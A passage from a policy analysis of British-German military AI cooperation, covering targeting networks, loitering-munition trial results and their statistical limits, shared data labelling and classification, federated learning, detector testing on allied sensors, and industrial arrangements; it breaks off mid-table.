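Britain's best-known military AI programme is the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect everything that can spot a target with the people who decide whether to attack and the weapons they would use. For example, a drone might film a vehicle behind a wood. Software would compare the picture with examples it has learned from, mark the vehicle as a probable missile launcher and check whether another sensor had reported something in the same place. It would then show an officer the target and the weapons within range, and the officer would decide whether to attack. Without such a network, soldiers may have to read out the position over the radio or retype it from one system into another.

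In 2025 the government pledged more than £1 billion for the network, with a basic version due in 2026 and the full one in 2027. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper published by the London defence think tank RUSI the day after the Berlin meeting, finds "strong foundations" but also gaps. It recommends that the ministry publish the network's technical standards, deal with a shortage of digital skills and test the connections at a realistic scale. Without the standards, companies have to work out each new connection separately with the ministry. RUSI also notes that the web was never meant to be a single product. That is sensible for software, but it makes it easy for the government to say it has met the 2027 deadline.

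ASGARD is the British Army's own targeting network, which it took to a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The latest results come from Haraka Storm, an annual British exercise in Kenya. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports that two tracked robots from the German company ARX Robotics scouted ahead there and were linked to ASGARD and to HX-2 drones. It was the first time the army had connected ground robots directly to its targeting network.

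The "10x" in that headline, a tenfold speed-up, comes from ARX, according to *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026). *ARX Robotics links UGV to British Army's ASGARD targeting network* (Singsit, 2026) also reports the link itself as an ARX announcement. The figure means little without the original time, because cutting an hour to six minutes could decide whether a launcher is still there when the drone arrives, while cutting a minute to six seconds would mostly take away the time an officer has to look at the picture. Until ARX or the army publishes the old time, the new time and the number of runs, the speed-up is a supplier's claim about its own product. The government's aim of making the army ten times more lethal, from its 2025 defence review, is even harder to test because lethality has no agreed unit.

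The British military depends on American software for some of its data work. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, a US company whose software combines separate databases so staff can search them and use them for planning and targeting. At the end of that year, the ministry awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without holding a competition.

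The British government published its Defence Investment Plan in June 2026 after long delays. Kemp, in *UK Defence Investment Plan*, found heavy spending on future air and naval programmes and fewer large items for army vehicles. That may increase the army's interest in drones and software. According to Shephard's *MAAF to test Britain’s shift from armour to distributed lethality in Estonia*, Britain and Estonia are exploring how drones, digital targeting and dispersed troops can complement heavy armour.

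The clearest British evidence on attack drones comes from exercises rather than large orders. In late 2025, Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* described Helsing as a strong contender in the ASGARD procurement and said the American company Anduril already had a contract with the British ministry.

In cyber defence, AI usually learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when activity looks unusual, such as a supply clerk's account copying thousands of files at night. An analyst then decides whether to block the account. Outsiders would need to know how many intrusions such a tool catches and how many false alarms it raises to judge how well it works. Armed forces have good reason to keep both figures secret, because attackers could use them.

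Language models in staff work are almost as hard to assess. An officer might have a model summarise forty situation reports on one page, then check the summary against the originals, so the time saved depends on how long the checking takes. In September 2025 the ministry signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google, which could let it run such models on sensitive data. The contract is not evidence of how many officers use the models or how often the summaries are wrong.

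### Germany

Germany's closest equivalent to the Digital Targeting Web is URANOS KI (*KI* is German for AI), an AI-supported surveillance network that the London arms fair DSEI describes as similar. Its software turns data from uncrewed ground and air vehicles into a picture of a large area for a brigade's staff. URANOS KI is mainly for surveillance, whereas the British network also covers the choice of weapon.

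The Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) has hired two competing teams to build an AI surveillance system. osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System* puts the contract for Airbus and the drone maker Quantum Systems at about €55.8 million and Helsing's at about €80.4 million. Each team delivers four complete systems, and the Bundeswehr will test them side by side for several years before it chooses one for series production. heise's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* reported a faster original timetable, with the successful system reaching the brigade in Lithuania as early as 2026, while DSEI gives 2026 to 2028 for a first usable version. The later date looks more likely because several years of trials are planned.

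The German army is also connecting reconnaissance drones to weapons, in a network due to reach the same brigade in 2027. Stark, a Berlin drone company, has described one set-up in which a Vector drone from Quantum Systems does the reconnaissance, software called Minerva handles command and control, and Stark's Virtus munition attacks. On 22 November 2026 the army began trying loitering munitions and an AI targeting tool in drills in Lithuania, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). Eleven days earlier, Helsing had launched Clarity, software that uses AI agents to recognise targets and assign weapons to them, according to hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026). The launch did not involve a Bundeswehr purchase.

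DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) explains how the HX-2 works in combat. The crew launches it from a catapult and normally flies it towards a target that the pilot of a reconnaissance drone has found. The HX-2 can also identify targets itself. Once the pilot confirms the target the AI has selected, the drone flies the rest of the way without further help. Used like this, it isn't an autonomous weapon system, because a person approves each attack. A Bundeswehr press text in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) likewise says that the Bundeswehr's own munitions attack after a decision by the operator.

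Germany has agreed to buy munitions from three makers.

| Munition | First order approved | Planned number | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing HX-2 | About €270 million, February 2026 | 4,300 | Passed live-warhead tests in mid-November |
| Stark Virtus | About €270 million, February 2026 | 2,200 | Passed live-warhead tests in late August |
| Rheinmetall FV-014 | Almost €300 million, April 2026 | About 2,500 | To qualify later than the other two |

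Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the figures for the first two contracts. They work out at about €63,000 per HX-2 and €123,000 per Virtus, though the contracts may well include launchers, training and development. For the third, Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* mentions around 2,500 drones but doesn't make clear whether the first order covers all of them.

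Few of these weapons are on firm order, so the published totals are easy to misread. The firm orders cover only munitions for testing, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which relies on hartpunkt's reporting. The German parliament allows series purchases only once a munition has passed full qualification. Its budget committee also capped each contract at €1 billion and wants to vote again before the ministry exceeds that, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Stark cites a framework worth €2.9 billion in Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026), but that is what the ministry could spend if parliament agrees.

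Published figures for the Virtus's flight time and range vary. Stark (2026) lists up to 90 minutes and over 130 km, n-tv's *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) gives 75 minutes and up to 130 km, and The Jerusalem Post gives a range of 100 km. The differences may reflect different versions or weather, but advertised ranges are not test results.

In the air force, AI is at an earlier stage. In 2023, Germany chose Helsing and Saab's German subsidiary to provide electronic warfare equipment for 15 Eurofighters. The sensors pick up an enemy radar's signals, and Helsing's software, Cirra, assesses the threat and tries to recognise what the radar's operator intends. The pilot can then jam the radar or avoid it. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing secures major contract to deliver AI for Eurofighter’s next-generation EW capabilities* reported that the concept phase was finished and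 that Helsing had run its own test flights, but that the system still had to be integrated into the fighter. The companies say the system greatly improves an aircraft's chances of survival, but they have so far flown it only on a test aircraft, not in a German Eurofighter facing a hostile radar.

Helsing also leads the software work for Germany's planned uncrewed combat aircraft. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the ministry had considered four possible main contractors and found that only Helsing supplied all the required evidence. The ministry wants to own the basic design so that other companies can build on it later. In November Helsing handed over the first version's source code, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). State ownership should give Germany more freedom to change the software or show it to an ally, but Helsing still knows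 the software far better than anyone else.

As in Britain, there is little evidence on AI for cyber defence or on language models. The Bundeswehr now has a revised AI concept, which took many years to arrive. *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie* ("Sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency") (Locker and Brink, 2026) is a September 2026 interview about the concept with Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, who heads the ministry's innovation and cyber department. It also covers why the Bundeswehr insists on its own operating system for drones. In 2025 the Bundeswehr's IT company signed a contract with Google for a cloud that is cut off from the internet. It can run language models on internal documents, but again the contract is no evidence of how well they work.

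### What happened in the peacetime trials

The first widely reported test of the Virtus with British forces went badly. Stark brought four of the drones to the Haraka Storm exercise in October 2025 and launched two, and both missed by a wide margin, according to Resilience Media. The outlet spoke to more than a dozen people with knowledge of the exercise, one of whom said a battery burst into flames in mid-air. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the *Financial Times*, instead reported that the aircraft caught fire on impact after a battery fault. It also cited insiders who said Stark left the range early because its tests had gone poorly.

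Stark objected to this version. In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a spokesperson said the trials were experimental and that the company had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. The two accounts could both be true if most of those missions were flights without a strike. But the two strike attempts are better evidence of how well the weapon works, because a loitering munition that flies well but misses has failed at its main job.

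Other companies defended Stark, as did a source in the British ministry, who told Resilience Media that a lack of failures suggests a developer isn't pushing hard enough, which is a fair point about prototypes. Competitors also had their own reason to defend Stark, because its failures might have made investors and ministries lose confidence in the whole industry.

Helsing did better at both trials. Its drones hit five targets in Kenya and 17 in Germany, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*. The German trial was a secret comparison at the Munster training area, also in October 2025. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, report leaked results in which Helsing's HX-2 hit with all 17 launches and the Virtus missed twice. Rheinmetall did not take part. Bloomberg's sources said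 the company had failed to present a working demonstrator, according to DroneXL (2026), yet the German parliament approved its contract three months later.

Seventeen hits out of 17 is a good result, but it doesn't prove a hit rate near 100%. If each launch is independent, a drone that hits 84% of the time would still get 17 in a row in about one series out of twenty. If Helsing's five hits in Kenya came from only five attempts, a drone that hits 55% of the time would match that result about as often. The test conditions matter at least as much as the number of hits. A parked truck on a range without jamming is much easier to hit than a moving one that a Russian unit is protecting.

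General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, responded to the reports in December 2025. According to Kohanets and Frolova, he said that the HX-2 and the Virtus had both achieved a hit probability above 90% in recent tests, which he considered enough to start buying. The Bundeswehr also released video from its Altmark training centre of a munition attacking a truck-sized target, and said that every participating manufacturer had scored direct hits. Breuer knows more about the results than any journalist, but the 90% figure is hard to assess without the number of launches, and the Bundeswehr's statement would be true even if each manufacturer had scored only one direct hit.

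The later German tests were more demanding.

| Test | Who ran it | Reported result | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, October 2025 | British Army | HX-2 hit five targets, Virtus missed twice | Two for Virtus, unclear for HX-2 |
| Munster, October 2025 | Bundeswehr | HX-2 hit 17 times, Virtus missed twice | 17 for HX-2, unclear for Virtus |
| Altmark, December 2025 | Bundeswehr | All makers scored direct hits | Unclear |
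| Ohrdruf, April 2026 | Bundeswehr | Network struck fixed and moving targets | Unclear |
| Meppen, August and November 2026 | Bundeswehr | Virtus and HX-2 passed with live warheads | Unclear |

The Bundeswehr tested several reconnaissance drones and munitions together at Ohrdruf. Its own account, published by Spartanat (2026), describes the results as positive and the project as on schedule. Moving targets are considerably harder for the software than a parked truck, because it has to keep recognising a vehicle while its position and shape in the picture change.

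Meppen is the Bundeswehr's test centre for weapons and ammunition, and the tests there had the clearest standard for success. According to CPM Defence Network, a munition had to hit its assigned target reliably, and its warhead had to go off properly and have the planned effect. A photograph from the trials shows a Virtus flying low towards a Leopard 1 tank. The tests were a substantial recovery for the Virtus after Kenya ten months earlier. But they did not complete the qualification, and they mainly covered the last part of the flight and the warhead, so they don't show how often the AI would mistake a tractor for a tank.

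### What happened in Ukraine

Ukraine has used German-made attack drones in far harder conditions. Helsing first agreed to supply 4,000 of its simpler HF-1 drones, which it produced with a Ukrainian company. Kyiv Post, citing a Bloomberg report from January 2026, says Helsing had delivered about half, and about 40% of those were still in storage. Ukrainian critics thought the HF-1 was expensive and ineffective, and Helsing was switching the contract to the HX-2.

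A German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, seen by Bloomberg, also reported problems with the newer drone, the HX-2. In front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, only 25% of the HX-2s launched. According to the presentation, both models also lacked the three AI functions they were supposed to have, for mid-flight guidance, guidance near the target and finding targets by camera. If so, the drones Ukraine received were much closer to ordinary remote-controlled ones.

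The presentation has weaknesses as evidence. A ministry spokeswoman said that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved it. The published accounts give a percentage without the number of drones, so 25% could mean one drone out of four. However, European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reports that the presentation came from a unit under the general in charge of the ministry's armed forces department, so it didn't come from a competitor or an outsider.

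Helsing (2026) rejected the report on the day it appeared. The company said that tests at the front had been successful, that the unit that ran them had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, and that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2. It also claimed hit rates at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. That claim is consistent with the leaked Munster result but doesn't address the complaint about launches. If only one in four drones launches, even a 100% hit rate means only one target hit for every four drones.

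A DW reporter later joined a Ukrainian crew testing the HX-2 near Pokrovsk. The motor didn't start on the first attempt because of a connection problem with the ground station that sometimes affects this type of drone. The drone then took off, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew gave up the mission. The crew hit a truck on its next mission, when the reporter wasn't present, and showed DW a video of the strike.

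Two flights are too few to establish a hit rate. The crew's commander said that the HX-2 could identify targets by itself, so at least this unit had a working version of an AI feature that the presentation had described as missing. He also said that the drone is vulnerable to electronic warfare, as most drones are, and that it can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. It might therefore pick a burnt-out truck, and the pilot has to notice before confirming the attack.

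Helsing had become more cautious by then. It told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their wartime performance. In January it had said that it was delivering several hundred drones a month to Ukraine and that their performance had been documented. Both statements can be true, because delivered drones can sit in storage, but the later one describes the evidence better.

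The older HF-1 offers some reason for optimism. A senior sergeant in the unit said it had also started poorly, but that Helsing had responded to the soldiers' complaints and the drone had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. This is one unit's estimate, and its soldiers have a support chat with Helsing and want better drones from the company. It is still the most useful combat figure available, and it is far below the results from German training grounds.

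There is even less evidence of how well the Virtus works. Militarnyi's *Tested in Ukraine* dates its first combat use to August 2025, in the Zaporizhzhia region, two months before it missed in Kenya. Stark said the system in Ukraine works differently, with the help of a reconnaissance drone, so success with one set-up doesn't show that the other works.

### Where the two inventories overlap, and where they conflict

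The HX-2 drone is the easiest place to start joint work. The British Army has linked it to ASGARD, and Germany plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania with it from 2027. The two armies could begin by sharing what they know about the drone, including failed launches and targets the software misidentified. Much of that information would be new to each side, because even the number of attempts is public for few of the trials.

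Their targeting networks also do similar jobs in the same region. Britain wants to try drones and digital targeting in Estonia, and Germany is building its reconnaissance and strike network for Lithuania. Only Latvia lies between the two countries. Both governments are aiming for 2027. A modest first goal would be for a British sensor to send a target to a German headquarters in a format its software can read, which would not require either army to give up its own system.

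Both air forces also fly the Eurofighter, but this offers fewer opportunities for shared AI in the near term. Germany has already chosen Helsing and Saab for electronic warfare on 15 of its aircraft, and Britain is buying a different radar with its own jamming functions. Changing either choice would cost more than the two countries are likely to save. Sharing data would be easier than sharing hardware. For example, both countries could train their software on the same recordings of Russian radar signals.

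The two armed forces also share American suppliers. Google provides cloud services to both, and NATO's military headquarters bought a Palantir targeting system in 2025, so British and German officers there can use the same product. That system could become the two countries' default way to exchange targets if their own networks don't connect.

The conflicts are mostly about how the systems are built and bought. Britain is adding many suppliers to a network whose standards RUSI wants the defence ministry to publish, while Germany has two rival surveillance systems and may not choose between them for years. Britain will miss its own deadline if it waits for Germany, but if it settles its data formats first, the system Germany chooses may need expensive changes. The German government also wants to own the core software of its uncrewed aircraft, while the British ministry has relied on Palantir's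 product for part of its data work. The two governments therefore start with different rights to inspect and change the software they use.

German rules could also slow down a joint product. The Bundeswehr can't buy loitering munitions in quantity until they pass qualification, but their AI software may change every few weeks, and Ukrainian units expect it to. RUSI recommends that Britain balance safety checks against speed and release software in steps. If Germany requires new tests after each important change and Britain does not, the two armies could soon have the same drone with different software.

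The British and German programmes overlap most in army targeting, but in the November 2026 agreement the ministers made AI part of a project between their cyber forces, which don't run ASGARD or buy the HX-2. The cyber forces could start with their own work, such as software that spots intruders on both countries' networks, but they would have to bring in the armies before working on targeting.

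## How can two armed forces develop and test AI together?

Britain and Germany could build one AI system together, or each could build its own and agree on how the two exchange results. Either way, they need comparable data and a common way of testing. Testing is probably the better place to start because it reveals fewer secrets. The ministers have put this work in the cyber lighthouse project, which is meant to include a secure network for sharing data, but neither government has publicly shown that the network exists.

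### The cyber lighthouse project

The project links Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command with Germany's Cyber and Information Domain Service. The British command had been renamed from Strategic Command only weeks before the ministers announced the project in October 2025. The German service dates from 2017 and has ranked alongside the army, navy and air force since 2024. Besides running the Bundeswehr's computer networks, it handles electronic warfare and military mapping.

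According to the British government's press release, *UK and Germany to jointly hunt Russian submarines from Lossiemouth*, the sharing of data, intelligence and tools will extend to NATO allies. The two organisations will also develop a secure cloud network that carries information in real time and defends against cyber attacks. For example, if German analysts found new malware on a Bundeswehr server, they could put its digital fingerprint in a shared store, and British software could look for the same file minutes later. Without such a network, somebody has to get the file released, copy it to another computer and send it.

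The German defence ministry (BMVg, 2025) described a more modest plan. It wrote that the ministers were planning a new lighthouse project and quoted Pistorius on cyber resilience and the protection of military networks, but it didn't mention a cloud. The two press offices may only have emphasised different things. But if Germany mainly wants to protect networks while Britain wants to share intelligence and tools, AI fits the British version better.

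There is little public evidence of what the two sides have built since. When Burnham and Merz listed their joint milestones in October 2026, they included a partnership against hybrid threats, which the Prime Minister's Office announced the same day in *UK and Germany launch joint-partnership to counter sabotage and cyber attacks* (2026). They did not mention the cyber lighthouse project or its cloud. Governments don't advertise secret networks, so the omission proves little. Still, at the end of November, Jia and Zheng described real-time links over secure clouds as a future prospect. For now the cloud is an announced aim, with no published size, location or opening date.

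Each country also has its own cloud plans, which a joint network would have to connect. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2023) described early Bundeswehr thinking about a private cloud in the military's own data centres, with other platforms alongside it. Bitkom complained that a cost calculation was largely missing, though it accepted that armed forces care more about services that survive an attack than about savings. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) stresses that military clouds also require lawful data management and control over the infrastructure. Two governments sharing a cloud would have to decide who may open each file, who holds the encryption keys and whether one government can shut the other out.

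### Why the ministers attached AI to a cyber project

Neither minister is known to have explained the choice. The most likely reason is that AI needs data and a safe way to move them, and the cyber project was already supposed to provide that. In their October 2024 communiqué, published by the UK Ministry of Defence, the ministers called cooperation on cyber, communications and information systems the "backbone and connective tissue" of the whole partnership. In May 2025, five months before the lighthouse project was named, the UK-Germany Defence Ministerial Council said the two countries were intensifying their work on digitalisation and cyber.

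The German cyber service also does more than defend networks. A background paper, BMVg's *Der Organisationsbereich Cyber- und Informationsraum* (2021), calls it a driver of digitalisation in the Bundeswehr. Some of its recent work is quite close to battlefield use. Wegner (2026), in *Bundeswehr-Software macht zivile Drohnen kriegstüchtig*, reports that Bundeswehr programmers at a training event called Digital Corvus 1 very quickly connected civilian drones to the military's own command system. In *Cyber-Inspekteur zu Combat Cloud, Kill Web und Bundeswehr-Satelliten*, an interview presented by Stache in September 2026, the head of the service, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, discussed combat clouds and the "kill web", a network that joins many sensors to many weapons.

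The German half of the project has people who know how to connect drones and command systems, even though the army owns most of the weapons. The arrangement's weakness is its data, because a project that protects networks collects login records and malware. These can train an intrusion detector but not a program that recognizes missile launchers.

### Pooling and labelling the data

Suppose the two armies want a program that finds military vehicles in drone video. British and German staff may label the training pictures differently. One team might label everything with tracks as a "tank", while the other separates tanks from armoured personnel carriers. They also need a shared rule for burnt-out vehicles. If British labellers mark a wreck as a target and German labellers don't, the program learns from contradictory examples, and adding computing power won't correct the problem.

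A quick check is to have both teams label the same 500 pictures and compare the results. Where the labels differ, the teams can rewrite the labelling guide before anyone labels another 50,000. For each picture, they should also record the camera, the height it was taken from, the weather and the time of day. They will need these details to find out why the program fails.

NATO already has standards for some of this. STANAG 4609 covers the format of motion imagery, and STANAG 4559 covers the interface that lets one country's system search another's library of reconnaissance data. Britain and Germany were among the nine countries that developed and tried such formats together from the 2000s in a project called MAJIIC. Each country kept its own ground stations and shared its images and radar tracks through common servers. The project is good evidence that allies can exchange reconnaissance data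 without buying the same equipment. But a format standard only ensures that a German computer can open a British video, and the two countries could still define a label such as "tank" differently.

### Getting secret data released

Jia and Zheng list two of the main practical problems as equipment built to different designs and the sharing of classified data between different systems. They are right about data sharing at least, because a picture can be secret for several reasons. It may show where a drone was flying or how sharp its camera is, or it may have come from a third country. The government that created a secret normally decides who else may see it.

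The two countries' secrecy levels don't match. Germany has a level called *VS-Vertraulich*, roughly "confidential", but Britain abolished its "Confidential" level in 2014. British staff generally have to treat allied material of that kind as "Secret". A German file can therefore be harder to use in Britain than in Germany, because fewer computers can hold it and fewer people can work on it.

Officials can't review a million pictures one at a time, so they could agree on rules for whole categories. For instance, any picture from a training area could be released once software has removed the coordinates. The two forces could also collect new data together. If British and German drones film the same vehicles at an exercise in the Baltics, the ministries can agree beforehand that everything from that week will go into the shared store.

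NATO's experience in Afghanistan supports this second method. From 2010 the allies connected their national systems in the Afghan Mission Network, with a common secrecy level for the mission, so staff no longer had to clear each message for each country. NATO later turned the approach into a general programme, Federated Mission Networking. The approach worked because information was shared from the start, whereas opening up old national archives is much slower.

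The trained model may itself be secret. Someone with a copy can search for its blind spots, such as a paint pattern that makes it miss a lorry. Under some conditions, an attacker can also recover parts of the training data from it. The two countries would therefore need a rule for setting the secrecy level of models as well as pictures.

### One model, two models or federated learning

The most obvious way to train is to pool both countries' data and build a single model. This usually gives the best results, because the training data covers both countries' vehicles, landscapes and cameras. It also requires the most trust, because each country hands over its pictures and both depend on one product. Any weakness an enemy finds in the model affects both armies.

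The two countries could instead train separate models and agree on a common interface. British software would send a German headquarters a short message with an object's position, its probable type, the time and a confidence score. Neither side would need to see the other's data or code. Allied artillery has worked like this for decades. Under a programme called ASCA, which includes Britain and Germany, one army's fire-control computer can pass a fire mission to another's, while each army keeps its own software.

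The confidence score is the difficult part of such a message. If the British program is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.9, but the German program is right only six times in ten at the same score, an officer who sees both on one screen will wrongly trust them equally. The two forces can correct this by running both programs on the same test pictures and adjusting the scores.

Federated learning lies between these two approaches. Each country keeps its own data and shares only updates to the model. Both start with the same model, train it on their own pictures and send the resulting changes to a common server. The server averages the changes and sends back an improved model, and the process repeats.

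The standard method gives a country with more data more weight in the average. Suppose Britain has 60,000 pictures and Germany has 40,000. After one round, one of the model's numerical settings has risen by 0.10 in Britain and fallen by 0.05 in Germany. The server then raises that setting in the shared model by 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. It does the same for millions of other settings, often over hundreds of rounds.

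The updates can still reveal some of the two countries' secrets. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker could reconstruct training images from the updates when each update came from only a few images. Using more images for each update makes this harder, as does adding random noise, though noise also makes the model less accurate.

Another common defence uses cryptography to hide each member's update and reveal only the total. This protects a hospital in a group of fifty, but with only two countries, Britain could subtract its own update from the total to get Germany's. Bringing in other E5 countries would help, but it would also mean more negotiation. Federated learning doesn't remove the labelling problem either, and it makes mistakes harder to find because neither side can look at the other's pictures.

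In the best-known allied precedent, the three AUKUS countries held a trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England, where drones and ground vehicles searched for military targets together. The British government reported that the countries had exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were flying. This shows that allies can swap models quickly when they have prepared for it, but the announcement gave no error rates, so it is unclear how well the models worked. The three countries had also shared intelligence closely for decades, which Britain and Germany have done to a lesser degree.

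### Why a good detector can fail on an ally's sensors

In an example with invented numbers, a detector scans 10,000 objects. Fifty are military targets, and the rest are things like cars, sheds and tractors. The detector finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. The army that built it then lends it to the other country, whose drones have different cameras, and there it wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

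| | Home country's sensors | Partner's sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 50 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | about 48 | about 48 |
| Other objects | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| False alarms | 199 | about 498 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19% | 9% |

Even on the home force's own sensors, a detector that finds 95% of targets gives four false alarms out of every five, because there are 199 ordinary objects for every target and a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. On the partner's sensors, fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. If an analyst needs 30 seconds for each alarm, the work grows from about two hours on the home sensors to about four and a half on the partner's. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag less than 0.5% of ordinary objects.

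The example assumes that the new cameras only add false alarms. In practice, the detector would probably miss more targets too.

The make-up of the test data matters as much as the detector. Suppose the two armies test it on 500 targets and 500 other objects. At home it would produce 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be right. On the partner's sensors it would produce the same 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% would be right. An official comparing the two percentages would see almost no problem. The shared test data therefore need to contain targets and ordinary objects in realistic proportions, or the testers have to recalculate the results for those proportions.

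The partner could share 1,000 ordinary scenes from its cameras rather than its whole archive. A 2% false alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms in those scenes and a 5% rate about 50, a difference far too large to be chance. The scenes would have to be different from one another, because 1,000 frames of one field contain little more information than a single frame. Missed targets are harder to measure because targets are rare. With only 50 in the test, each additional miss lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, so the countries would gain a lot from pooling their images of targets.

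Both sides should also keep the test pictures away from the people who train the model. Developers who see them will start to fix the model's mistakes on those particular pictures, perhaps without meaning to, and the score will rise faster than the detector improves. Each country could keep its own hidden set and run the other's model on it, if the other is willing to lend a sealed copy. The country running the test would then have to share only the scores.

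### What research and recent trials add

Armed forces rarely publish how a detector performed on an ally's equipment, so the clearest measurements come from civilian research. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets for testing models in conditions that differ from their training. In one, a model identifies tumours in microscope images of tissue. It was right about 93% of the time on new images from the hospitals in its training data, but only about 70% of the time on images from another hospital. The disease was the same, but the hospitals prepared and scanned the tissue differently.

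In a more recent study, *MMLA*, Kline and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they filmed wild animals from low-flying drones at sites in Kenya and Ohio. Standard detectors did noticeably better at some sites than at others, though further training on the new footage helped a good deal. The effect is likely to be worse for military vehicles because their crews, unlike the animals, try to avoid detection by using nets and decoys.

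This research shows that some data from the new conditions can restore much of the lost performance. But its results can't be used to predict how much performance a military system would lose. One detector lost 23 points at a new hospital, but a military one might lose five or 50 on a German drone, and the two armies can only find out by testing it.

The published results of the British and German trials of 2025 and 2026 are too limited to separate the effects of different conditions. A joint trial would be more useful if it changed one thing at a time. The two armies could fly a British and a German drone over the same vehicles on the same morning, run the same software on both videos and then repeat the flights in rain or under jamming. They could then tell whether the camera, the weather or jamming had caused a failure.

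NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 called for an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI, using facilities in member countries. NATO's older standards mostly deal with how systems exchange information, which is easier to standardise than how often software is allowed to be wrong. Jia and Zheng's doubts about common British-German standards are reasonable, but the two countries don't need a complete standard to start. They could agree on a test for one kind of detector and extend it once they have used it.

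### Fielding the software and keeping it up to date

A detector goes out of date when an enemy changes its vehicles or an army buys new cameras, so the two countries would have to keep testing it after the first soldiers receive it. Suppose an update cuts false alarms on British drones from 2% to 1.5% but raises them on German drones from 3% to 4%. Britain would want to install it and Germany would not. If each country follows its own preference, they will soon have two versions of the detector, and a fault that one country fixes may remain in the other's version.

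They could avoid some of this by automatically running every update on the same set of test pictures from both countries. An update that makes either country's results clearly worse would not go into the common version. This rule would slow down updates, so they would probably need an exception for urgent ones, such as a fix for a new Russian decoy that fools the current version. They would also have to keep adding new pictures, since software that does well on last year's vehicles may fail on this year's.

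The two countries would save more time by recognising each other's test results. If a British test centre has shown that an update works in rain, Germany could accept the result and test only what is specific to its own drones. Each country would still have to do its own legal checks, and both would need a contract that gives them the right to change the software.

Soldiers have to report mistakes in a form that the other country can use. Developers can do little with "the drone picked the wrong vehicle", but if the report includes the software version, the video and the confidence score, they can reproduce the error in either country. Some of these videos will be secret, so the release rules set at the start of the work matter here too.

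### How much trust each kind of cooperation needs

| Form of cooperation | What the partner receives | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open competitions | Ideas and unclassified prototypes | Little |
| Common labels and test methods | Documents | Little |
| Hidden test sets | A sealed model in one direction, scores in the other | Moderate |
| Federated learning | Model updates that may reveal some data | Moderate to high |
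| One model from pooled data | Pictures, code and weaknesses | High |
| Acting on the other country's alarms | Influence over the use of force | Very high |

Germany already runs open competitions with foreign teams. The Cyberagentur, a state agency that funds cyber security research, held one called SPECTRA with participants from 17 countries, according to idw. It had practical and visionary tracks and was meant to take ideas to a field test within a few months. SIGNAL Media (2026) describes its successor, MARLIN, a six-month maritime security contest for teams from NATO and partner countries. Entrants try out communications, sensors and networking, and the winners receive €100,000, plus up to €40,000 to develop and test their technology. Neither contest is specifically about AI, but Britain and Germany could use the same format to compare detectors on unclassified video.

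The last row of the table requires little secret data. A British alarm might consist of a position and the words "probable launcher". But a German officer who fires because of it relies on British cameras, labels and software, and perhaps on a test that no German has seen. Sharing a few facts can require more trust than sharing a large archive of old training pictures, so common tests are valuable even if the two countries never build a common model.

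Liaison staff can help two armed forces cooperate where documents don't. Germany and the United States signed a framework for cooperation on cyber and IT in the first half of 2020, months after agreeing to work more closely. The Bundeswehr credited the quick result above all to the initiative of a German liaison officer on the American joint staff. It also warned that such relationships are often harder to maintain than to start. Britain and Germany could each place a data specialist in the other's cyber command before the talks in 2027, at almost no cost and without waiting for the cloud.

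## Who would build it, who would pay, and who could export it?

Neither government has chosen a supplier or named a budget for the joint AI work. The most likely builders are German companies that have opened plants in Britain, because they can present themselves as local in both countries. Germany has more money to spend than Britain, where a dispute over the defence budget led the defence secretary to resign in June 2026. Exports could be difficult later, because a product with parts from both countries may need a licence from each.

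### The companies with plants in both countries

In the first year of the Trinity House Agreement, German companies promised to invest £800 million in the British defence industry over a decade and create 600 jobs, according to *UK and Germany to jointly hunt Russian submarines from Lossiemouth*. That averages £80 million a year, about 0.1% of the British defence ministry's annual spending.

| Company | What it makes or plans to make in Britain | Published promise | Owners |
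|---|---|---|---|
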